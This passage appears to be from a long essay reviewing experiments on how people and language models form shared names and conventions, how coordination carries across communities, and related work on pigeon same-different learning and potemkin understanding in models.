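*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial-language game with 27 items that varied in shape, colour and number, with three values for each. Players learned nonsense words such as "watopo" for 15 of the items and then used them to communicate, changing them as they liked. The listener had to choose the right item from four. People saw pictures, but the model, Llama 3 70B, read each item's shape, colour and number as text, so it did not have to recognise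 them in an image.

Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Mixed pairs of a person and a model also improved as they played. They communicated successfully about 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but finished behind both the human pairs and the model pairs. So a person and a model can build a working vocabulary from almost nothing, but some gap remains even when the model has no picture to interpret.

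That doesn't settle the argument over tangrams, because the game also removes most of the need for interpretation. Nobody has to decide whether an item looks like a skater or a dancer, since the researchers have already divided the world into shapes, colours and numbers. The mixed pairs' progress is what we would expect whether perception or a difference in interpretation had caused their difficulty with tangrams.

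The two explanations predict different mistakes. Suppose a researcher gave 50 fresh copies of GPT-5 the same description from a human game, "the ice skater". Most copies would choose the same wrong figure if the model had its own stable interpretation, but their choices would scatter if it saw the figures poorly. An accuracy score counts both patterns only as errors. Until someone examines the pattern of mistakes, the claim about interpretative biases is a reasonable guess, because poor perception of the figures could also explain GPT-5's errors.

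The newest models in the repeated games described here date from late 2025. Repeating the games with the stronger models of 2026 would help show whether weaker perception explains the gap between models and people. If it does, better perception alone should close the gap; otherwise, much of the gap should remain.

### When model pairs got worse

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found almost the opposite result for model pairs. Their task used photographs of baskets instead of tangrams. The director saw twelve baskets in a certain order and described them one by one, and the matcher had to put them in the same order while ignoring some extra baskets. The two players could chat as much as they liked and kept the same roles for all four rounds.

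Human pairs again improved, from 80% to over 90%. Pairs of GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, started at 92% and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round, and almost as many in later rounds as they had in the first.

The results differ partly because the players had different amounts to learn. Baskets have handles, lids and colours that a literal description can pick out, so the model pairs did well immediately and could hardly improve. The tangram pairs began at 56% and could improve much more. Jones's players also got feedback after every choice, which let them link a description to a figure straight away.

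Scores also declined for a reason that has little to do with naming. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. A matcher who understood every word would then put the right basket in the wrong place, and the score would drop as though they had misunderstood. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this contributed to the decline.

They had also turned the model's reasoning off, to keep its replies quick. In a small follow-up they turned it back on, with these results for model pairs:

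| Reasoning setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

With twelve baskets, each misplaced basket lowers the score by 8.3 percentage points, so most of the changes in the lower three rows amount to one basket. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these conditions no more than twice. They concluded from the lack of steady improvement that there was no evidence of common ground, but a pair that starts at 92% or 100% cannot improve steadily. The decline may well depend on running the model without reasoning. Jones and colleagues used the low setting, which could explain part of the conflict.

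However, the descriptions stayed long at every reasoning setting. The two studies' results are consistent, since neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.2 shortened its messages to a copy of itself much unless told to.

The basket pairs also show that a matcher can choose correctly even when reference fails. In one game between copies of GPT-5.2, the target was a picnic basket with a lid, but the director described a dark oval basket with a pale band. The matcher repeated that description and then correctly placed the picnic basket, so something other than the description led it to the target.

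Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50% whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, it ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which model directed. Each result comes from only one or two runs, and the reasoning settings differed, but the results suggest that a model can work well with its own copy and badly with a different model. If so, success between copies is poor evidence that a model shares anything with people.

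The pairs of one person and one model failed differently depending on who directed. When GPT-5.2 directed, people understood it quite well at first, with 85% accuracy, but accuracy then fell by about 15 points a round, partly because the model lost its place in the order and partly because it kept introducing new wording. When a person directed, accuracy was the lowest of any group in the first round and never improved. At least until the model lost its place, it had more trouble understanding people than they had understanding it. A simple mismatch between how people and the model see things would have hurt both arrangements from the start.

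### Is the wording specific to the partner?

Two players may keep using the same words for reasons unrelated to their partnership. Any two English speakers describing a red triangle will probably both say "red" and "triangle". To tell whether players have a pact, a researcher needs to know how much their wording would overlap if they had never met.

Wang and colleagues estimated this by creating pseudo-pairs. They combined a round from one pair with a round from another pair that had described the same target at a similar stage of the game. Both speakers in a pseudo-pair had talked about the target before, but not to each other. The researchers applied the method to 45 GPT-5 pairs and to recordings of 42 human pairs.

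For people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared with the partner were about seven times higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs. One pair, for example, came to call a figure "the batman", a name a stranger would have no reason to use. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real pairs and pseudo-pairs. The copies of the model seemed to be using wording they already had in common before the game.

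This is a good test of whether players track their own partner, but the result for GPT-5 is less decisive than it looks. Its turns were about eight times as long as people's, and a message that long will nearly always contain some phrase the other speaker used. GPT-5's score was therefore so close to the maximum that a real partner could hardly have raised it. When Wang and colleagues instead counted the amount of shared wording, the real pairs scored slightly higher. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to form pacts. The researchers stopped a game whenever a director gave away the target's label, so the model pairs mentioned each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for the human pairs.

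Partners in the GPT-5 games succeeded in 95% of rounds, close to the human rate of nearly 100%, but they barely shortened their descriptions and made more mistakes as the game went on. Neither group was told to be brief, but people had a reason to be because talking takes effort, whereas adding another forty words took GPT-5 no extra effort.

Jones's model pairs clearly used the history of the game, but that doesn't show they had formed a pact. A researcher could check by replacing one copy halfway through with another that had played with the same figures but a different partner. If accuracy held up, the copies would have learned about the figures from the history, but nothing about each other.

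### Which player does the adapting?

When a person and a model coordinate successfully, the person may have done most of the adapting. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, looked at what people do differently in a word game when their partner is a model. Two players each write down any word, then see both words and try to write the same one on the next turn, without reusing a word.

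In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar". The person then chose "stairs", which goes with a cellar, while GPT-4o chose "rays", which goes with sunshine. Each had followed the other's word, so their new words did not match either. They matched on the seventh turn, when both chose "door".

Twenty people played with human partners and with GPT-4o, and the researchers sometimes misinformed them about which partner they had. Pairs reached the same word in 78% of games between people and 72% of games with GPT-4o, a difference that was not significant. However, games with GPT-4o took longer, averaging 8.4 rounds compared with 6.4 between people. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o.

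Cazalets and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model moving towards them more than a person would, and stayed where they were to let it come. That is a sensible way to avoid passing each other, which is what the players did with "stairs" and "rays". What people were told about their partner made no detectable difference, so they seem to have reacted to how it played. With only twenty people, though, the study could have missed a small effect of the label. GPT-4o's unusual vocabulary may also explain part of the delay.

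The similar success rates would have hidden all of this. A score in a coordination game measures how well the pair does together, so two pairs can get the same score even if a person in one of them has changed their whole approach.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the baskets. One person kept describing a basket as the front-facing rabbit, and GPT-5.2 kept asking whether it had little feet. By the third round the person was mentioning the feet, so the pair had a phrase in common, but only because the person had given in. Pairs in which a person directed GPT-5.2 used more words and turns than any other kind of pair in the study.

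Sometimes the model adapts instead. In the artificial-language game, mixed pairs developed vocabularies closer to those of human pairs than to those of model pairs. Paired copies of Llama often used one word for several items, while mixed and human pairs used shorter and more varied words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner in their experiment. A model that picks up a person's words has learned something about using them with that person, though here the words only had to cover three shapes, three colours and three numbers.

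Training can change how much a model contributes. Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded their model for communicating successfully in few words, and it developed short names that human listeners could follow. As Jones and colleagues point out, the model always spoke and the people always listened. People are good at working out what a strange abbreviation must mean, so we can't tell from this result whether the model could have followed a name a person had invented.

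Using conversations that have already finished prevents people from adapting to the model during the test. In an earlier experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, models read transcripts of people playing a matching game and tried to identify the targets. The directors had been talking to another person, so they could not adjust their descriptions to help the model. Human readers of such transcripts get better over the rounds as they learn the pair's names for things. The models were much less accurate than human readers and did not improve.

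## Does success with one community carry over to an unfamiliar one?

A player who has learned to match one group of people may still fail with another. People who move abroad face this problem, and economists have used coordination tests to see how well they cope.

### Tipping in two countries

In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked 155 students at a business school in the north-eastern United States to rate each possible action in two situations on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". In one situation, someone has finished a $10 lunch and must choose a tip of 0, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15 or 20%. In the other, someone has arranged to meet a classmate in the library and may arrive anywhere from 10 minutes early to 30 minutes late.

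Participants could earn money by giving the same rating as another participant, so they had reason to give the rating they expected from others, whatever they thought themselves. If a group has a social norm, the norm should act as a focal point, and the ratings should reveal it.

Each student rated the actions three times. In the first two rounds, they tried to match a random participant from the university and one born in the same country as them, in either order. In the last, they gave their own opinion, with no partner and no payment. This is similar to the comparison between "pick" and "coordinate", except that the reference population also changes.

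The 46 foreign-born students correctly adjusted their answers about tipping to the community in question. Their own favourite tip averaged 15.6%, but they estimated the university's at 16.6%. Among students from countries where guidebooks recommend less than 12%, the tip rated most appropriate was about three percentage points lower when they were trying to match a compatriot than when they were trying to match a fellow student. Students born in the United States gave nearly the same answer for themselves (16.9%) as for the university (16.7%).

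Krupka and colleagues also compared the ratings with travel guides. The tip students thought their compatriots would approve of correlated at 0.40 with the tip guides gave for their country. For punctuality the correlation was only 0.15, and most comparisons between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers could classify countries only as more or less punctual than the United States, so they may have missed real differences.

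Eleven of the countries had just one participant each. For these students, such as the only Kenyan, the guidebooks took the place of actual partners from their country. The guidebooks, one of which dates from 1988, put the usual American tip at 12%, while the American students most approved of nearly 17%. The tip that people most approve of can be higher than the one they usually leave, which may explain part of the gap. But a player who had learned about American tipping from those books would have matched these students badly.

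### Partners from another country

The foreign students were living in one of the two communities and had been born in the other. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, paired people across a wider cultural gap. More than 1,000 people, most of them in India or the United States, played an online game with three options, one equal and two unequal. A press release, *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), gives the payoffs. If both players chose the equal option, each got 30 cents. If both chose the same unequal option, one got 50 cents and the other got 20. If their choices differed, neither got anything. A player who expects the other to hold out for 50 cents should settle for 20.

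Most people chose the equal outcome, but players in India chose the unequal ones significantly more often than players in the United States. Players predicted their own population's choices more accurately than the other's, and they also matched their own population more often and earned more with it. Indian players wrongly expected Americans to favour unequal outcomes as Indians did, and Americans expected Indians to play like Americans. Jackson attributed this to players projecting their own culture onto the other one.

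These players understood the rules and had money at stake, but still did worse with foreigners. So if a model fails to match people in a community it hardly knows, that alone is poor evidence that it lacks a human concept. An American who doesn't know how much to tip in Lima still has the concept of a tip, though she lacks part of a Peruvian's conception of one. A fair test would compare the model with human outsiders as well as with members of the community.

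Abitbol put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 people from 45 countries and got more mixed results. Heads made up 69% of the answers, compared with 86% in Schelling's sample. Only 30% chose noon as the time to meet, whereas nearly all of Schelling's respondents did, and only 25% chose the bridge on a map, compared with 88% of his. But 83% divided $100 into two equal piles, close to his 88%. An equal split may carry over better than a meeting time because it depends less on people's daily routines.

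The two samples also differ in ways other than culture. Abitbol's participants were unpaid volunteers from the TED website who answered online, and some of the questions were reworded. Abitbol also told some participants that their partner came from another culture, which made no significant difference to how well they coordinated. Perhaps the description was too vague to use. The participants also all spoke English and used the same website, so they may have had more in common than people from different countries usually do.

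Some communities are also easier to match than others. *Collectivism-individualism*, a study of Chinese and Israeli players, found that the Chinese coordinated better and relied on two main strategies, while the Israelis used four. A model could know both communities equally well and still score lower with Israelis, because Israelis would score lower with one another than Chinese players would. The model's score means little unless we know how often two members of the community match each other.

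### Knowing a word and knowing who knows it

Communities differ in their words as well as their choices. According to the theory of communal lexicons, which follows Clark's idea of communal common ground, speakers choose words partly by considering which ones someone from the listener's community is likely to know. *The integration of communal lexicons in communication* tested this with children at a school in Vadodara, Gujarat, India, where a Hindu majority and a Muslim minority mix every day.

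Only the older Muslim children consistently changed their words to suit their listener's religion. Younger children had trouble predicting which words each community would know, even when they understood the words themselves. The study suggests that children from a minority have more practice with the majority's vocabulary, and more need of it, than the other way round.

A child can therefore know a word without knowing who else knows it. Hindu children shared classrooms with Muslim children and had plenty of chances to hear how they spoke, but seemed less attuned to the difference. Exposure to a community evidently does not guarantee that a speaker will adapt to it, and the same may be true of a model that has read text from all over the world.

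### What to expect of a stranger

*From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical account of how a speaker could apply what they learn from particular partners to strangers. The speaker has beliefs about how people in a community generally use words, and separate beliefs about how each partner uses them. With someone new, the speaker starts from the general beliefs. The new partner's behaviour then changes the speaker's beliefs about that partner a lot, and about the community a little.

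For example, a doctor with a new patient should allow for the chance that the patient doesn't know the term "sclerotic aorta", though she could use it safely with a new colleague. If the patient turns out to be a retired nurse, the doctor can use medical terms like this one for the rest of the appointment, but she shouldn't conclude that patients in general know them.

A version in Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, has three levels: a population, the communities within it and the partners within each community. Let Θ stand for the habits of the whole population, θ for those of one community, φ for those of one partner, and *D* for what the speaker has seen that partner do. Then

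P(Θ, θ, φ | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | φ) × P(φ | θ) × P(θ | Θ) × P(Θ).

The left side is how strongly the speaker should believe in a particular combination of habits after seeing *D*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right side multiplies four things: how well the partner's habits would explain what the partner did, how typical those habits would be of the community, how typical the community would be of the population, and how plausible the population's habits were before the speaker saw *D*.

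We can work out what this predicts for strangers from the simulations in *Respect the code*, which represent the link between a word and an object as a number. The population's number varies around 0, each community's number varies around the population's, and each partner's varies around their community's. The variance, a measure of spread, is 1 at every step.

Suppose a speaker from the red community has learned that one red partner links "skater" with a certain figure with strength *x*. This strength is the sum of three independent deviations with equal variances, one shared by the whole population, one shared by the red community and one specific to the partner. The speaker's best guess is therefore that each contributed *x*/3. A red stranger shares the population's and the community's deviations, so the best guess for that stranger is 2*x*/3. A stranger from a blue community that the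 speaker has never met shares only the population's deviation, so the best guess is *x*/3.

If the speaker has met *n* red partners and their average is *x*, the guesses become 2*n*/(2*n* + 1) × *x* for a red stranger and *n*/(2*n* + 1) × *x* for a blue one:

| Red partners met | Share that carries over to a red stranger | Share that carries over to a blue stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
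| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

At most half of what the speaker has learned from red partners carries over to the blue community, however many red partners they meet. Meeting other communities helps far more. A speaker who knows *m* communities thoroughly can carry over *m*/(*m* + 1) of those communities' average to a new one, which is two-thirds for two communities and nine-tenths for nine.

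The exact shares depend on the equal variances, which were chosen for the simulations rather than measured in real communities. If communities hardly differed, nearly everything would carry over. But the pattern is useful for thinking about models, because it shows that more text from the same people cannot make up for missing communities, even if the learner reasons perfectly.

Sometimes a speaker has to infer which community a stranger belongs to. In a 1987 experiment that Hawkins and colleagues describe, people who had lived in New York City discussed pictures of its landmarks with people who had never been there. After a few remarks, they could tell whether their partner knew the city, and they adjusted their descriptions accordingly.

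*Respect the code* also tested whether people treat strangers as the account predicts. In the experiment, 132 people played in groups of four, and each group had a colour, red or blue. Each player paired with the other three members in turn, and partners alternated in describing four tangrams to each other. Descriptions got shorter as a pair kept playing and lengthened when players changed partners, but they started shorter with each new partner than with the one before. At the end, everybody wrote descriptions for an imaginary new member of their own group and for an imaginary member of the other group.

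People used 8.0 words on average for their own group and 8.9 for the other, compared with 9.4 at the start with their first partner. The descriptions for outsiders were also more like those from early in the game, before the group had settled on its own names. People had never met the other group, so they couldn't have known its names for the figures. Instead, they went back towards descriptions that anyone might understand.

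The effect was small, perhaps because a coloured avatar is a weak reason to think of somebody as an outsider. When 500 new people tried to identify the figures, the descriptions for outsiders were slightly easier to understand, but only if the writer had written them first. Still, the experiment shows that noticing that one doesn't know a community, and saying more as a result, is a skill that doesn't depend on knowing that community.

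### A board game in four languages

*Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) tests models on Concept, a board game in which one player marks icons on a board and the others guess what they stand for. In one example, the icons "building", "metal", "flag", "blue", "white" and "red" stand for the Eiffel Tower. The guesser has to work out from how the clue-giver grouped the icons that the colours describe the flag and not the building. The clue-giver has 118 icons to choose from, and so has to rely on associations that the guesser will share.

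Gevers and Daelemans collected records of 100 games in each of four languages, about 1,000 rounds per language, from a website where people play board games. They gave seven models the final clues from each round, written out as words, and allowed ten guesses. Only an exact match with the answer counted.

| | People | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 27% | 35% |
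| Spanish | 95% | 22% | 31% |
| Dutch | 94% | 14% | 24% |
| French | 94% | 14% | 21% |

The gap between people and models is smaller than it looks. People could guess as often as they liked, and they solved only 63% of rounds within ten guesses. Several people could also guess in the same game, and the clue-giver could adapt the clues to their wrong guesses but not to the models'. When Gevers and Daelemans replayed each round step by step, adding the new clues and the human players' wrong guesses, the models did worse than with the final clues alone, and they often repeated answers that the prompt had already listed as wrong.

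Comparing languages is more useful here, because the models had the same limits in all four. Llama 3.3's success in English did not fully carry over. It solved 35% of the English rounds, but 20% of the Dutch and 15% of the French. People did slightly better in the other languages than in English, so those rounds were not harder for them.

It is unclear what the models lacked. They may have understood French less well, or known less about French films and sayings. Three of the seven were worse than people by an especially wide margin on expressions and quotations, which would fit a lack of cultural knowledge, but this result comes from the English rounds. Six of the models could also write only ten tokens (fragments of words), so a long French title may not have fitted.

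The amount of training text doesn't explain everything either. Most of the developers list French and Spanish as supported languages but not Dutch, yet the models did about as well in Dutch as in French. Gevers and Daelemans report that English instructions worked better in a small trial, but that they used translated instructions for the main test. That may be a mistake in their description. If it isn't, the French results may understate what the models had learned about the French answers.

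Language is also a poor proxy for community. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima know different television programmes, while French and Dutch players on the same website may know the same habits of play. The models date from September 2024 to August 2025, and several are small or cheap versions, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Absent, described by outsiders, or unused

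A model could fail with an unfamiliar community because the community is absent from its training text. For example, a village whose language has no written form may have firm but unrecorded rules about who greets whom first. The model can only generalise from the communities that do appear in its training text. On the hierarchical account, its best answer is a cautious one close to the average of those communities, and people from outside the village would do no better.

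It could also fail because the training text mainly gives outsiders' views of the community. The model would then have plenty of what Clark calls outside information, as distinct from inside information, such as the 12% tip in the guidebooks. Visitors write about what surprises them, and members rarely explain to each other what they all take for granted. A model trained on visitors' accounts might be confident and wrong, and its mistakes would resemble the guesses of well-read foreigners.

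Alternatively, the model might have the right information but use it only when the prompt draws attention to it. This may be why Aharon and colleagues' culture prompt raised agreement between models when it named a city. The Hindu children in Vadodara met Muslim children every day, so they too may have had the right information but not used it unprompted.

If a model has information about a community but doesn't use it, a developer could fix this with a better prompt or more training in when to use it. Neither would help if the training text leaves the community out, and collecting more text about the community could make things worse if outsiders wrote it.

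### Telling the causes apart

The tipping game would be a good starting point because it has a fixed list of actions, works in plain text and already has a way to vary the partner. A researcher could choose several communities that differ in how much has been written about them and by whom. Members of each community would rate the actions, trying to match one another's ratings. Outsiders who had read about the community would then try to match the members' ratings, as a benchmark.

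The model would play under three conditions. In the first, the prompt would include only the name of the partner's community and no other information about it. In the second, the prompt would include an instruction to recall what the model knows about the community's customs before answering, but no facts about them. In the third, the model would read conversations between community members about eating out, with any direct statement of the answer removed.

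| Cause of failure | Community named | Told to recall its customs | Given members' conversations | Mistakes resemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from training text | Fails | Fails | Improves | Answers for better-known communities |
| Described mainly by outsiders | Fails | Fails, perhaps with more confidence | Improves | Outsiders' guesses |
| Information unused | Fails | Improves | Improves | Answers for better-known communities |

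The pattern of mistakes matters because scores alone would not show whether a community is absent from the training data or has been described there by outsiders. A model that failed even with the conversations would have some other problem, such as a poor grasp of the language. A few ordinary comprehension questions would help check for that.

This design is weak because people outside the company that trained a model usually don't know what the model has read. Researchers could solve this by removing all text by or about a community before training a model. That is expensive for a large model, but a small one would be enough to show whether the test can detect the community's absence from the training data. Researchers could also use conventions that did not exist when the model was trained.

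A researcher could create unfamiliar communities by having two groups, red and blue, each spend an afternoon inventing names for the same set of objects. The researcher would describe the objects to the model in words, since GPT-5 may not see tangrams well. The model would read the red group's conversations, then interpret short messages from a new red member and from a blue member. It would also write messages to both, losing points for every word. Without this penalty, a model that sent everybody a full description would do well without distinguishing between the groups.

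A model that tracked the relation would use the red names with the red player and fuller descriptions with the blue one. If it then read the blue group's conversations, it should switch to the blue names with the blue player and keep using the red names with the red one. A model that had picked up only the latest vocabulary would use the blue names with both.

Tests with invented conventions can show whether a model learns a convention from a few examples and uses it only with people who follow it. A newcomer needs the same ability to learn the rules of a real community. But these tests cannot show what the model knows about real communities, and a few invented nicknames are much simpler than a real community's manners.

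### Very diverse beings

The problem is hardest when nobody has met the reference population. The AI researcher Andrew Critch bases an idea about morality, which he calls "Schelling goodness", on an imaginary coordination game. For example, somebody asks intelligent beings from all over the cosmos whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the same answer as the rest. Critch thinks they would settle on "bad".

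Critch argues that anything that lasts as a separate agent has some boundary between itself and its surroundings, and that agents tend to survive where others respect those boundaries. Stealing, in a very general sense, means taking something from inside another agent's boundary without its agreement. A rule against stealing is simple, and he expects beings with very different bodies and histories to be able to find it, much as strangers on a plain might find the centre.

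The game is hypothetical. Critch does not claim that beings across the cosmos are trying to agree, or that they all refrain from stealing. A community can have an obvious answer to a moral question and ignore it in practice. Most people in a town might have sex before marriage while knowing that "bad" is the winning answer about it. The tipping game has the same limitation, since it measures what people jointly recognise as an appropriate tip and not how much they actually tip.

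One objection is that the answer depends on who counts as a player. If every living thing has a vote, bacteria have most of the votes. If votes are weighted by the resources each civilisation controls, a few that conquered everyone around them may decide the outcome. If the population includes only civilisations that have succeeded in something like the way ours has, another civilisation could apply its own standard of success and get a different population. Schelling's students chose Grand Central because of who they were, and defining the population more vaguely doesn't stop the answer from depending on who is in it.

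The answer also depends on which acts the question groups together. A civilisation might punish theft among its own members but allow theft from foreigners. If asked whether stealing is good or bad, its members may find the question badly put rather than answer "good". An English speaker would react the same way if asked whether taking things is good or bad, with no distinction between a gift and a burglary. If asked about the two kinds of theft separately, the civilisation's members might easily agree that stealing from each other is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

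Critch replies that groups belong to larger systems. A group that steals from another acts like a thief within a group, and the larger system can likewise thrive on trade or break down through conflict. This is a good reason to think the rule could apply at more than one scale. It is less clear that the foreigners in the example would see that it does, because they would first have to regard the two groups as parts of one system, which they deny.

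The question about stealing might not arise for some beings. A civilisation of countless copies of one mind, all working towards the same goal, might move resources between copies whenever that was efficient. It could still work out what others meant by "stealing" and play the game, since Critch stipulates that everyone is trying to converge on this question. But then the choice of question partly shapes the result, because a question that matters to humans may not be one that the population as a whole would have picked.

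In the hierarchical account, Schelling goodness is a claim about the habits of the whole population of civilisations, made by people who know only one. Human communities differ from each other, but they may count as a single sample because they share a planet and an evolutionary history. Nobody can estimate from one sample how much civilisations vary, so nobody can calculate how much of what humans know would carry over to another. Asking language models wouldn't add a second sample, because they have learned from human text.

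## Can a system respond correctly to a relation without the human concept of it?

A model that used the red group's names with red players and the blue group's names with blue players would be tracking a relation, but it could still be relying on a cue that correlates with that relation in the test. Psychologists who study animals have argued about this possibility for decades, mostly over sameness and difference, which seem much simpler than a convention.

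### Pigeons, sameness and variety

Training a pigeon on some items and testing it on others can show whether it has learned about sameness. *Avian Visual Cognition*, an online book about how birds see, describes a 1983 experiment in which pigeons had to peck one key when they saw two circles or two pluses, and another when they saw one of each. After 2,208 trials they were right 87% of the time. When the researchers switched to red and green displays, accuracy in the first session was only 59%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so most of what the birds had learned was about circles and pluses.

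Good scores on new items can be misleading too. In another early experiment, pigeons that had learned to match red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue. But as *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out, pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. They could have been responding to the new colours as if they were the old ones.

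In *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, Young and Wasserman (1997) used much larger displays. Their pigeons learned to give one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different icons, and they did the same with icons they had never seen. When some icons in an array matched and others didn't, the birds' responses depended on how varied the array was. Entropy, a measure of variety, predicted the responses better than rival accounts did. The birds may therefore have learned to respond to variety without learning the concepts of same and different.

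If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the icons in a display are of kind *i*, the entropy of the display in bits is

H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

With 16 identical icons there is only one kind, so *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the entropy is 0. With 16 different icons, each kind makes up 1/16 of the display, and the logarithm of 1/16 is −4.

| Display | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
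| 16 icons, eight of one kind and eight of another | 2 × 1/2 × 1 | 1 bit |
| 16 icons, eight identical and eight all different | 1/2 × 1 + 8 × 1/16 × 4 | 2.5 bits |
| 16 different icons | 16 × 1/16 × 4 | 4 bits |
| 2 identical icons | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 different icons | 2 × 1/2 × 1 | 1 bit |

A pigeon trained on displays with entropies of 0 and 4 bits might put the boundary between "same" and "different" at 2 bits. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bird would respond to them as "same". It would get every identical pair right and every different pair wrong, scoring 50%.

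Pigeons did struggle with small displays. According to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Cognition*, their performance falls to chance when the number of items drops to two. People have no such trouble, since two different icons are as clearly different to them as sixteen. The pigeons seem to have learned to respond to variety, which was a reliable guide to sameness and difference in the training displays but not in the small ones.

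Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that there is a discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds. On their view, an animal can respond to how varied a display looks without representing sameness as a relation that could hold between any two things, such as two tunes or two arguments.

### Do the pigeons have the concept after all?

In *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, Wasserman and Young drew a different conclusion from the same findings. Baboons and human adults also use entropy to tell same displays from different ones, so Wasserman and Young proposed that entropy is at the root of the concept. If this is right, we can't conclude that pigeons lack the concept just because they use entropy. But human and pigeon abilities could still differ greatly even if both are based on entropy, and people can also easily judge a single pair.

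In 2005, the psychologists Blaisdell and Cook reported that six pigeons had learned to choose between a matching pair and a non-matching pair of coloured shapes, shown side by side. This undermines the claim that pigeons can't handle two items, but it doesn't rule out the use of entropy. A non-matching pair still has 1 bit more entropy than a matching one, and a bird sensitive enough to variety could use that difference.

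*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes a task that is harder to explain by the variety within a display. Pigeons saw one photograph and then another, and had to peck the second if it matched the first or a white square if it did not. They learned the task with a large set of photographs and did very well with new ones. Each display contained only one picture, so the pigeons had to compare it with something they remembered.

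Pigeons may also use different rules in different tasks. In experiments by Cook and colleagues, a "different" display had a patch of one element against a background of another, with an entropy of just under 1 bit. Pigeons learned this easily, even though Young and Wasserman's pigeons struggled with pairs that differed by a full bit. *Avian Visual Cognition* suggests that Cook's birds may have learned to look for the odd part of the display, while Young and Wasserman's judged its overall variety.

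Even pigeons doing the same task can differ in what they attend to. *Focused and distributed* examined six pigeons that had learned to sort images into categories, where one feature always gave the right answer. A model fitted to their choices indicated that one bird attended only to that feature and another mostly did, while the other four spread their attention over several features. Knowing that the group learned the category therefore doesn't tell us what each bird learned.

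This evidence suggests that pigeons do more than detect variety, and their success with photographs makes it likely that they can compare two things. The original experiment with 16 icons could not have shown this, because a bird that judged variety would have got the same score as one that judged sameness.

### Tests designed around human mistakes

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalises the same problem for language models. Let *X* be the set of all items that might be examples of a concept. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each item a 1 if it counts as a valid example and a 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. The interpretations people may hold form a set *F*ₕ, which contains *f*\* and the ways people misunderstand the concept.

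A keystone set is a smallest set of items such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of them is *f*\*. In other words, it is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the concept. Exams for people can be short because people misunderstand things in only a few ways, and a good examiner knows what those are.

For example, suppose a haiku is any poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, and the only items are the four poems below. People either use this definition, accept any short poem of three lines, or think a haiku must also be about nature.

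| Interpretation | 1. Frog, 5-7-5 | 2. Traffic jam, 5-7-5 | 3. Snow, 5-8-5 | 4. Limerick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any three short lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Must be about nature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An examiner needs to ask only about poems 2 and 3, not the limerick, because anyone who judges both correctly has the concept. Someone who thinks a haiku must be about nature will wrongly reject the poem about the traffic jam, and someone who accepts any three short lines as a haiku will wrongly accept the one about snow.

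If a machine could hold any interpretation at all, four poems would allow 2⁴ = 16 of them. Four of these (1100, 1101, 0100 and 0101) give the right answers about poems 2 and 3, but three of the four are wrong about poem 1, poem 4 or both. A machine with the interpretation 0101 would accept the traffic jam and the limerick but reject the frog. It would get full marks on the exam despite a misunderstanding that no person would have.

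Mancoridis and colleagues say that a system has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone set correctly but misinterprets the concept. They conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models can hold the same interpretations as people. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a test designed for people may fail to detect the misunderstanding.

The sets don't need to be identical for the test to work, though. If the machine could hold only 1100 or 0011, it could misunderstand haiku in a way no person does, but the two questions would still reveal the mistake. A test fails only if the machine could hold a wrong interpretation that passes. A critic of a particular test therefore has to show that a model can pass it and still make strange mistakes, not just that models make such mistakes.

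Treating all 16 interpretations as equally likely is also unrealistic, because models learn from human writing and their training may favour some simple rules over arbitrary lists. The number of interpretations open to a model is probably somewhere between the three in the table and all 16, but nobody knows where. With only four poems, more questions would narrow the interpretations. But a real concept covers an unlimited number of items, so some rival interpretation will fit any finite set of answers. Kripke's rule-following problem raises the same difficulty about people.

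### Defining a concept and using it

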